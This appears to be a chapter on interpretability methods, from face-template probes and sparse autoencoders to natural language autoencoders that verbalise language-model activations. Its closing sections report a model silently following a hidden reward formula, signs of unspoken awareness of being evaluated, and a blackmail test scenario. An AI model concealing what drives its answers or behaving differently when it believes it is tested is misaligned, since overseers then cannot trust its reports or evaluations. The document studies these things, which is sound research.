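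Written explanations can name facial features, but they are easier to believe than to verify. *VerLM* (2026) describes a model that compares two faces in words. One sample answer lists an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes, a straight nose and thick eyebrows as matching features, and a small mole in one picture as an insignificant difference. Millions of people fit that list, so it cannot justify a match with one person. An operator can check the mole against the photographs, but cannot tell from the answer whether the listed features determined the score.

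### Building the reason in

Rudin concluded that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She argued that an explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases, and its users may not know which ones. She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again as accurately as a commercial system did.

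Her point about accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so an interpretable image model first has to find meaningful parts. Her argument about faithfulness is weaker against heat maps than against simplified copies of a model, because a heat map is a summary, and a summary can be incomplete without being false.

Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, built a face matcher on this principle. Their network, RRFNet, cuts the 112-pixel crop into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, encodes each one separately and averages the vectors. The similarity of two photographs is then exactly a sum of contributions from pairs of patches:

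similarity = (sum, over all pairs of patches, of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of the first photograph's summed vector × length of the second's)

Suppose each face has only two patches. In the first photograph, the woman's eye patch is (1, 0) and her mouth patch is (0, 1). In the second, they are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The two eye patches contribute 0.8, the two mouth patches 1, the first mouth with the second eye 0.6, and the first eye with the second mouth 0. Dividing the total, 2.4, by the lengths of the two photographs' summed patch vectors, 1.41 and 1.79, gives a similarity of 0.95. The eyes account for 33% of the score, the mouths for 42%, and the likeness between a mouth and an eye for 25%.

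RRFNet compares each of the 33 patches in one photograph with all 33 in the other, which makes 1,089 pairs. In frontal and profile views of the same person, only 20% of the patches were most similar to the patch in the same position. The sum of the contributions is exact, but it is difficult to explain because it often doesn't reduce to a statement such as "the eyes match".

Making RRFNet interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. On seven tests, the version with 56-pixel patches averaged up to 95.7% and the version with 28-pixel patches up to 95.2%, compared with 95.1% for ArcFace trained on the same photographs. Training took three to five times as long. RRFNet's maps also did better in deletion and insertion tests than maps added to ArcFace afterwards, although part of that difference may come from using different networks. Each small patch still covers about 5 cm of the woman's face and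 is encoded by a deep network, so the sum shows where the faces are alike but not what makes them alike.

### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, shows what a decision was based on. One network turns the picture into scores for concepts that people have named, and a simple final step makes the decision from those scores alone. Training sets the weights in this final step, unlike in the passport-photo check described earlier, where a person wrote the rule.

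Suppose a model judges two photographs by three concepts and gives "same eye shape" 0.9, "same nose shape" 0.8 and "same scar" 0.1. The final step calculates

*z* = 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 − 3.5 = 0.2

and converts it to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) = 0.55. An operator can see that the scar is holding the result down. If she looks at the photographs and finds the scar in both, hidden by glare in one, she can set that score to 1. Then *z* is 2.9 and the probability 0.95. A heat map offers no such way to correct the decision.

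This works only if each concept score carries information about its own concept and nothing else. During training, the "same nose shape" score for pairs with matching noses might come out as 0.80 when their hair colour differs and 0.85 when it is the same. Both values are acceptable, but the final step can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". From these two scores, a model could tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even when the pictures contained neither a 4 nor a 5.

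Leakage undermines both uses of the model. An operator who reads "same nose shape, 0.85" doesn't know that the score also encodes hair colour, and correcting it to 1 changes the hair colour information too.

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the final step. This leaves much less room for hidden information, but it also discards doubt, as rounding did in the passport-photo check. Another is to train the final step on labels that people supplied, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed combining yes-or-no concepts with a separate channel for information the concepts leave out. The channel restores accuracy and keeps that information apart from the named concepts, but the part of a decision that passes through it has no explanation.

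Concept bottlenecks reduce accuracy in some cases but not others. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck used 112 concepts, such as wing colour, to correctly identify about 80% of birds from 200 species, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did at least as well as the ordinary network. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues used a language model to suggest concepts and CLIP to score them, which avoided labelling by hand. Their model reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the network it was built on.

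It is harder to list all the relevant concepts for faces than for birds, because experts have already listed the features that separate bird species, but nobody has a list that separates a million people. A short list of named concepts would leave out distinctions that a face encoder now uses. The more useful those distinctions are, the more training rewards a model for leaking them into its scores for the listed concepts.

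## Finding out what an internal vector contains

The scores in a concept bottleneck are readable because people chose the concepts before training. The 512 numbers in the woman's template have no labels. To find out what such a vector contains, investigators can use methods that require a named property and labelled examples. Other methods start from unlabelled vectors, and investigators name the properties they find afterwards.

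### Probes and their controls

Of these methods, probing requires the most specific guess about what a vector contains. To find out whether templates record glasses, an investigator encodes several thousand photographs, labels each one "glasses" or "no glasses", and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the template. A linear probe multiplies each number in the template by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get *z*, and converts *z* to a probability with the same formula as the final step of the concept bottleneck. For a two-number template (0.8, 0.6), weights of 4 and −2, and a constant of −1, *z* is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 1, and the probability of glasses is 0.73.

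Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on face templates in 2020 and could accurately predict up to 74 of 113 attributes, including hairstyles, beards and accessories, even though the encoders had not been trained to record any of them.

High accuracy can mislead, because a probe also learns. With 512 weights and a constant, a linear probe can split almost any 513 templates into any two groups, however arbitrary. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed control tasks in 2019. Working with language models, they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising, so they judged probes by the difference:

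selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

For faces, a researcher could assign each person to group A or B by coin toss, then test the probe on new photographs of the same people. Suppose a linear probe scores 93% on glasses and 60% on the coin-toss groups, while a larger network scores 95% and 90%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 33 points for the linear probe and 5 for the network. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence that the templates record glasses, even though its score on glasses is slightly lower.

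Templates make memorising especially easy because they are built to identify people. A probe can learn that one man always wears glasses without learning to detect glasses. Testing it on people who were not in its training data prevents such memorising from improving its score.

A linear probe can fail even when the vector contains the information. For example, if two entries had the same sign for people with glasses and opposite signs for everyone else, no linear probe could find the pattern. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the vector, but not whether the system uses it.

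### Attributes in the distances between faces

Leroy and colleagues looked for attributes in the distances between templates instead of training a probe. They used photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male" and "smiling". For each label, they compared the template distances for pairs of people who share it with those for pairs who differ in it, and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the pairs who share a label are closer than some distance, compared with 25% of the pairs who differ, the gap at that distance is 0.15.

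For a large majority of the labels, the gap was too big to be due to chance. But it was always well below 1, so no attribute divided the templates into separate clusters the way identity does.

Attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs tended to have the most influence. Leroy and colleagues measured this consistency with entropy, which is 0 for a label that never changes and 1 bit for a label, such as smiling, that applies to exactly half of a person's pictures. Across five encoders, the rank correlation between an attribute's entropy and its influence ranged from −0.57 to −0.66. This fits with training on identity labels, which rewards encoders for relying on features that don't change from one picture of a person to the next.

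They then examined variation within one person's templates. Using synthetic faces, they changed one attribute slightly at a time and recorded the direction in which each template moved. For pairs of nearby templates, they averaged

1 − cosine of the angle between the two movements

The result is 0 if all the templates move in the same direction and about 1 if their movements are typically at right angles. A low value means the encoder responds to the attribute consistently, so the attribute has a recognisable direction. The three encoders tested responded most consistently to head angle and age, and least to contrast and illumination. The woman's template therefore probably still carries some information about how she held her head.

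To check the measure, Leroy and colleagues trained the encoders further on faces that varied in only one attribute. The value for that attribute rose more than it did after training on any other attribute. The sensitivity to illumination is low only in relative terms, since lighting differences still caused many errors on the Eclipse test.

### Concept directions

If an attribute has a direction, an investigator can ask whether moving along it changes a network's answer. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2018, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The investigator collects photographs that show a concept, such as glasses, and a random set of other photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept direction *v* points straight across the classifier's boundary towards the glasses. For each input,

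sensitivity = sum of the products of matching entries of *v* and the gradient of the output with respect to the activation

TCAV score = (inputs with a sensitivity above zero) ÷ (all inputs tested)

The method was designed for classifiers and uses inputs that all belong to one class. For a face matcher, the output could be the similarity to one stored template. If *v* is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), the sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, so a small step towards "glasses" raises the similarity. If the sensitivity is positive for 70 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.7.

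TCAV produces a direction for any two sets of photographs, even random ones. As a control, the investigator repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the photographs with glasses, and discards the concept if its scores look like the random ones. The score uses only the sign of each effect, not its size, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as one with a large effect.

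Probes and TCAV can only find properties that someone thought to test for. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) notes that this is a serious limitation when the relevant cues are local, mixed together or specific to one image dataset.

### Pictures that excite a unit

Investigators can use feature visualisation without choosing a concept in advance. They choose one unit of the network, and a program adjusts the pixels of a random picture to make that unit's value as large as possible. Without further constraints, the result often looks like coloured static. Investigators therefore add constraints that favour smooth, natural-looking pictures, but these also affect what appears in the picture. A simpler alternative is to collect the real photographs that give the unit its highest values.

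Some units are easy to describe. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector, which responds to pictures that contain a curve. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A picture that maximises such a unit's activation may show only one of them.

### More features than numbers

Polysemantic units make sense if a network stores more features than its vectors have entries. Suppose a vector has only two numbers but has to record three features, "glasses", "beard" and "hat". The network can give them three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

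glasses = (1, 0); beard = (−0.5, 0.87); hat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the matching entries of the vector and the feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. A face with only glasses has the vector (1, 0). The sums are 1 for glasses and −0.5 for both beard and hat, so the layer correctly reads 1 for glasses and 0 for the other two. The method also works for a face with only a beard or only a hat.

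The readings become less accurate when features occur together. Glasses and a beard add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear, but at half strength. If a man has all three features, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and all three readings are 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

This scheme is called superposition. It also makes single entries hard to interpret, since the first number here changes with all three features. A vector of 512 numbers has room for thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere much less than these three do.

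Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features, and some features don't correspond to straight directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions from the vectors alone. It has two parts. The encoder turns a vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

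loss = (squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction, without using any fewer features.

The face with glasses and a beard shows why the penalty is necessary. With λ at 0.1, here are three possible descriptions of (0.5, 0.87):

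| Strength of glasses, beard, hat | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | (0.45, 0.78) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The first two descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly, so the true one has a lower loss than the one with an imaginary hat only because of the penalty. The third has the lowest loss even though its strengths are too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Newer versions avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, either for each vector or on average across a batch.

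Older methods, known as sparse coding, search for the best description of each vector separately. A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes a description in a single step, which is much faster but can miss the best one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) returns to sparse coding to look for more consistent concepts.

### Finding and editing features in a face template

In August 2026, Todorov, Rot and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to face templates in *SCOUT*. They trained one autoencoder for each of four encoders, using templates from about 17 million photographs. Each autoencoder describes a template's 512 numbers using about 32 features from a dictionary of 8,192. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

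The dictionary contains directions without names. To find a feature for baldness, SCOUT works as follows:

1. **Pick examples.** CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, scores the training photographs against phrases such as "bald person" and "thick hair". SCOUT keeps the 1,024 highest and the 1,024 lowest.
2. **Rank the features.** Each feature's score is the share of bald examples in which it is active minus the share of the other examples. A feature active in 90% of the first group and 5% of the second scores 0.85.
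3. **Check the label.** SCOUT collects the 10,000 people whose photographs activate the feature most strongly. It keeps the feature only if CLIP classes at least 80% of them as bald.
4. **Edit the template.** SCOUT adds the feature's direction *d* to the template *x* with a strength α, then scales the result back to length 1:

new template = (*x* + α*d*) ÷ length of (*x* + α*d*)

5. **Look at the result.** A separate network turns the edited template into a picture, and CLIP scores it for baldness using phrases that played no part in choosing the feature.

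At a strength of 0.4, the average baldness score rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the encoder. If *d* is at right angles to *x*, the edited template has a similarity of 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.4²) = 0.93 with the original. For four other concepts, two independently trained picture generators showed changes in the same direction, so the effect is unlikely to come from the quirks of one generator.

Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with two programs, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, that edit a picture of the face and then encode it again. The table gives the largest average gain in the concept's score that each method reached, followed by the similarity between the edited and original templates:

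| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT preserves similarity much better, but its similarity isn't measured in quite the same way. It comes directly from the two templates, while the other programs' results must first pass through a generated picture and the encoder, both of which can add errors.

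The edits also did little damage to matching. The researchers edited one template in each same-person pair from LFW, using every direction in the dictionary at a strength of 1. Without edits, the share of missed matches was between 0.2% and 0.33%, and the edits raised it by at most 0.5 percentage points. However, LFW is an easy test, and the threshold allowed 1 false match in 100. At the stricter thresholds that border agencies and phone makers use, the same edits could cause many more missed matches.

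The features capture only part of a template. For the ArcFace encoder, templates rebuilt from them have an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the originals, so about 41% of a typical template's squared length (1 − 0.77²) lies outside the rebuilt direction. Todorov and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a compact dictionary of directions, not a replacement for the template. The name "bald" may also be incomplete. Most bald people are men and many are older, so the same direction may also make a face more masculine or older, and a test that scores only baldness wouldn't detect those changes.

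### The case against sparse autoencoders

The dictionary depends partly on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights, often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to appear in both, while rare ones vary. If a feature for scars appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to say whether the encoder has such a feature. Several dictionaries can also rebuild the same vectors equally well, so a low loss does not show that a dictionary is the true one, if there is one.

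A feature can also fail to activate on some instances of its concept. In one example from language models, a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word has absorbed part of the first feature's direction. Similarly, a "glasses" feature in a face dictionary might not activate on sunglasses. Investigators detect such gaps by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept, but this requires the labelled examples that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

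Feature labels can also be misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features of the language model Llama 3.1. Another model had labelled each feature after reading texts that activate it. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, Llama completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph. Both features seem to respond to a string of letters rather than a meaning.

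Ronge and colleagues also found features with accurate labels. A different coffee feature, from an earlier layer, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the results show that a label can be badly wrong but not how often.

The most damaging evidence came from comparisons with simpler methods. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on over 100 classification tasks, including some with few examples or wrong labels. Probes built on sparse features sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The same year, a Google DeepMind team reported that linear probes were better than sparse features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave its work on sparse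 features a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes when the concept is already known and sparse autoencoders for exploration. This is a reasonable defence, because a probe for glasses will never reveal that an encoder also responds to the reflection of a studio lamp. But it means that sparse autoencoders produce hypotheses, each of which needs its own test. SCOUT partly does this by testing its features with new phrases and edited templates, although an investigator still has to supply the concept to search for.

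Work on vision models has the same strengths and weaknesses. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that recognises aircraft. The rebuilt vectors preserved 99.8% of the variance, but that didn't guarantee clean features. Some features matched recognisable parts, such as the windows of business jets. Others were mixtures, including one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear and sometimes to the engines, but only on Boeing 737s.

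It is difficult to measure how clean a sparse autoencoder's features are, because photographs rarely come with a full list of the concepts they contain. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that artificial scenes have known contents but are visually too simple to test large dictionaries. A set of bird pictures with controlled changes is more realistic, but it was designed for concept bottlenecks. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) still treats the interpretability of vision autoencoders as an open question.

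### From templates to words with one linear map

An investigator can avoid both labelled examples and a dictionary of unnamed features by borrowing a model that already connects pictures with words. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, did this in September with a single table of weights. They encoded the same photographs with a face encoder and with a general image-text model such as CLIP, then looked for the table *W* that best converts one set of vectors into the other:

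converted vector = (template − average template) × *W* + average CLIP vector

The best *W* minimises the total squared distance between the converted vectors and the real CLIP vectors. Suppose each vector has only one number, and three photographs have templates of −1, 0 and 1 and CLIP values of −1.9, −0.2 and 2.1, all measured from their averages. The best *W* is the sum of each template value times its CLIP value, divided by the sum of the squared template values, which is (1.9 + 0 + 2.1) ÷ 2 = 2. A new template of 0.5 then becomes 1. With 512 numbers on each side, *W* has 262,144 weights, and a computer can still calculate them in seconds, without further training of either model.

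Once the system has converted a template, it can treat it like any other CLIP vector. Rubab and colleagues searched templates by description, turned them back into faces and matched them with names. They compared the results with the image-text model's own vectors, which set a practical target, and with two controls. One control used the template without converting it, apart from adjusting its length, and the other replaced *W* with a table of random weights. The best encoder in this table is a vision transformer trained with AdaFace's loss:

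| Task | CLIP's own vectors | Best face encoder | ArcFace | Unconverted | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search, 9 queries on age, sex and ethnicity | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.733 | 0.278 | 0.289 |
| Text search, 22 queries on facial attributes | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.457 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Attributes kept in the rebuilt face | 87% | 83% | 80% | 61% | 63% |
| Right name chosen from 500 | 88.7% | 63.0% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

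The search scores are mean average precision, which is 1 if every face that fits a description ranks above every face that doesn't. The templates scored nearly as well as CLIP's own vectors, and with two other image-text models they sometimes scored slightly better than those models' own vectors. Rubab and colleagues suggest that this is because a face encoder ignores backgrounds that can mislead a general model. Given these scores, an operator could search a gallery of templates for "a person wearing eyeglasses" without having the photographs.

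The map depends on the pictures used to fit it. Fitting it on one collection and searching another lowered the score for one transformer encoder from 0.761 to 0.610, and ArcFace's from 0.734 to 0.365, which is not far above the controls.

Two existing image generators turned the converted templates into realistic portraits. Across both generators, the portraits matched the original photographs on 76% to 83% of seven attributes, such as beard, glasses and hair shade. Two unrelated faces match on about 60%, which is a more informative baseline than zero. For ArcFace and the generator in the table, the portraits scored about 70% of the way from the random control to CLIP's own vectors.

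The rebuilt faces preserved little of the person's identity. ArcFace gave different photographs of the same person an average similarity of 0.49 and photographs of strangers 0.08, while the rebuilt faces scored only 0.05 to 0.08 against the originals. Faces rebuilt from CLIP's own vectors scored little better, at 0.10 to 0.11, so much of the loss comes from the generators. Arc2Face, a generator made for faces, reached 0.24. The random table also produced plausible portraits, but they showed nearly the same generic face every time. A realistic picture is therefore not evidence that the method has recovered anything about the person.

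To name a face, the system compares the converted template with CLIP's vectors for phrases such as "a photo of [name]". With the best encoder, the right name ranked first among 500 celebrities in 63.0% of cases, compared with 0.2% by chance, and in the top ten in 92.0%. No one in the test appeared in the photographs used to fit the map. When the list grew to 4,000 names, another transformer encoder's accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 49.5%.

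The type of network made a large difference. A convolutional encoder trained with the same loss and photographs as the best transformer named only 24.7% correctly. The image-text models are also transformers, which may make the conversion easier, but four encoders are too few to support a general rule.

The names come from CLIP, which learned them from captions, so the method works best for famous people. Rubab and colleagues used the number of pictures of each person in LFW as a rough measure of fame. Accuracy was 11.6% for people with one picture and 95.2% for people with more than 50. Even the people with one picture had appeared in the news, so the method is probably even less likely to name a private person correctly.

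The system is also poor at recognising when the right name is missing. In a test where half the people were on the list, the researchers set a threshold that gave a false name to 1% of the people not on it. At that threshold, the best encoder correctly named only 25.9% of the people on the list.

### What a stolen template can reveal

These results show that a thief could learn about people from a passport office's stored templates, even without photographs and though each template is only 512 unlabelled numbers. With public models and one linear map, the thief could find the templates of older women with glasses, produce a rough likeness of each and name some of the well-known ones. The woman at the passport desk is unlikely to be named this way, but her approximate age and hairstyle could be exposed.

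The thief needs pairs of vectors to fit the map, and getting them normally requires the same face encoder and a few thousand photographs. Rubab and colleagues used 3,500 pairs for the naming test. Earlier methods of rebuilding faces took more work because an attacker had to train a separate network for each face encoder, but some recover identity better. The linear map can't add information about a person that the template lacks, so if the woman's scar barely affects her template, the rebuilt face won't show it.

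Rotating every template by the same secret amount would leave all similarity scores unchanged and make a map fitted to ordinary templates useless. But because a rotation is linear, a thief who obtained enough rotated templates with matching photographs could fit a new map that both undoes the rotation and converts the templates. Rubab and colleagues therefore propose that designers look for a transformation that keeps matching accurate but prevents any linear map from connecting the templates to public models. They leave designing one to future work.

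## Putting a network's internal states into sentences

The methods described so far return a label, a score or a picture. A sentence can express more, such as what a model is about to do and why. Researchers have tried this mainly with language models, because a copy of the network that computed an activation can also generate text describing it. Vision-language models process pictures in the same kind of layers, so many of these methods could in principle apply to the woman's photograph too.

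### One word at a time

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". The simplest way to look for an intermediate step, such as "Texas", is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a table with one row of weights for each vocabulary token, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer.

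Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the rows of the table are (1, 0) for "Texas", (0, 1) for "Austin" and (−1, 0) for "Ohio". A middle-layer activation of (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, so "Texas" gets a share of 0.72 and "Austin" 0.27. If the final activation is (1, 3), "Austin" gets the largest share, 0.87. These readings suggest that the model used Texas as an intermediate step to Austin. Veikherman and colleagues used the same idea to search picture tokens for the word "red".

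Earlier layers may arrange information differently from the last one, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Both versions return single tokens, which can be too short to identify a concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". A single-token lens can show only "black", which would fit "black coffee" equally well.

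### Questions about an activation

A language model can describe an activation in words if engineers substitute the activation for one token's vector in the model's input and add a question. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, do this without any training, but training the model to read activations works much better. Karvonen and colleagues call a model trained this way an activation oracle. The training examples need known answers, so researchers often take conversations that begin with an instruction, such as one to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to answer questions about activations from later in the conversation.

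An oracle suits an investigator who already has a specific question, but it can guess an answer from the question itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by about 10%. Asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names.

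*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the answers easier to check by adding a step that people can inspect. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest matches. A decoder, an adapted copy of the language model, receives only those 16 concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so the question cannot influence which concepts it keeps. Huang and colleagues first trained the pair to predict the next stretch of web text from a model's activations, which needs no labelled answers. They then trained the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about its user.

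In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder about the model's concerns, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, a concept labelled as legal or formal contexts was among the strongest. This only modestly supports the decoder's answers, because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events.

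Their other example is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of these cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. As a date, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Meng and colleagues had already shown that suppressing neurons associated with dates corrects the error.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

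Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions that don't depend on a question or on examples with known answers. Their natural language autoencoder uses three copies of one language model.

- **The target model** supplies the activations, and its weights stay fixed.
- **The verbalizer** receives an activation in place of one token's vector, along with a fixed instruction to describe it, and writes four or five short passages.
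- **The reconstructor** is a copy cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear step turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original.

Training lowers the average squared distance between the original activation and the estimate:

loss = average of (squared distance from the activation to its reconstruction)

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance from the activations to their mean)

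If the loss is 0.3 and the variance of the activations is 1.0, the descriptions explain 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.7 of the variance. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation scores 0. The same loss gives a lower score when the activations vary less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the variance is 1 minus the squared length of the mean activation. If that mean has length 0.6, the variance is 0.64, and a loss of 0.3 gives a score of 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.53.

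The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English, so their style has to come from elsewhere. Training has two stages.

1. **Warm start.** An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads passages that break off at a random point and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what follows. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activation from the summary. After this stage, the descriptions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
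2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor's error determines the reward for each. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. It also adjusts the reconstructor to do better on the descriptions it has just read. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its style after the warm start.

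By the end of training, the descriptions explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores kept rising. The warm start prevents this, but its summaries are one model's guesses, based only on the text, about what another might be processing, and the verbalizer may inherit any bias in them.

A verbalizer's readable English could also contain a hidden code, for example in the order of its sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

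The method requires a lot of computation. It produces about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Training it for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them, *d*, to the activation *h*:

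new activation = *h* + α × (length of *h*) × *d* ÷ (length of *d*)

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the edit produced the intended rhyme about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that the rabbit passages correspond to something that affects the rhyme. But adding a vector derived from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely in any context.

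A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When "reward" was changed to "penalty" in the descriptions and the resulting vector was added at a single token, Claude gave more odd numbers than when a random vector was added. The behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Claude's public interface.

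The most useful finding concerned early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The same pattern appeared in conversations that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is strong evidence because the descriptions suggested a specific fault that people could look for without relying on the verbalizer.

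### Unspoken awareness of being evaluated

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. To look for such recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had another model grade the descriptions of those tokens. A response counted as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

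These percentages don't measure how often Claude believes it is being tested. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, the rule would mark about 5% of responses as aware, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail someone, Claude wrote about a possible test more often than the sampled descriptions mentioned one.

No one can observe what Claude believes, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its beliefs. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction for "being tested" and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to seem more natural, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone working in a lab.

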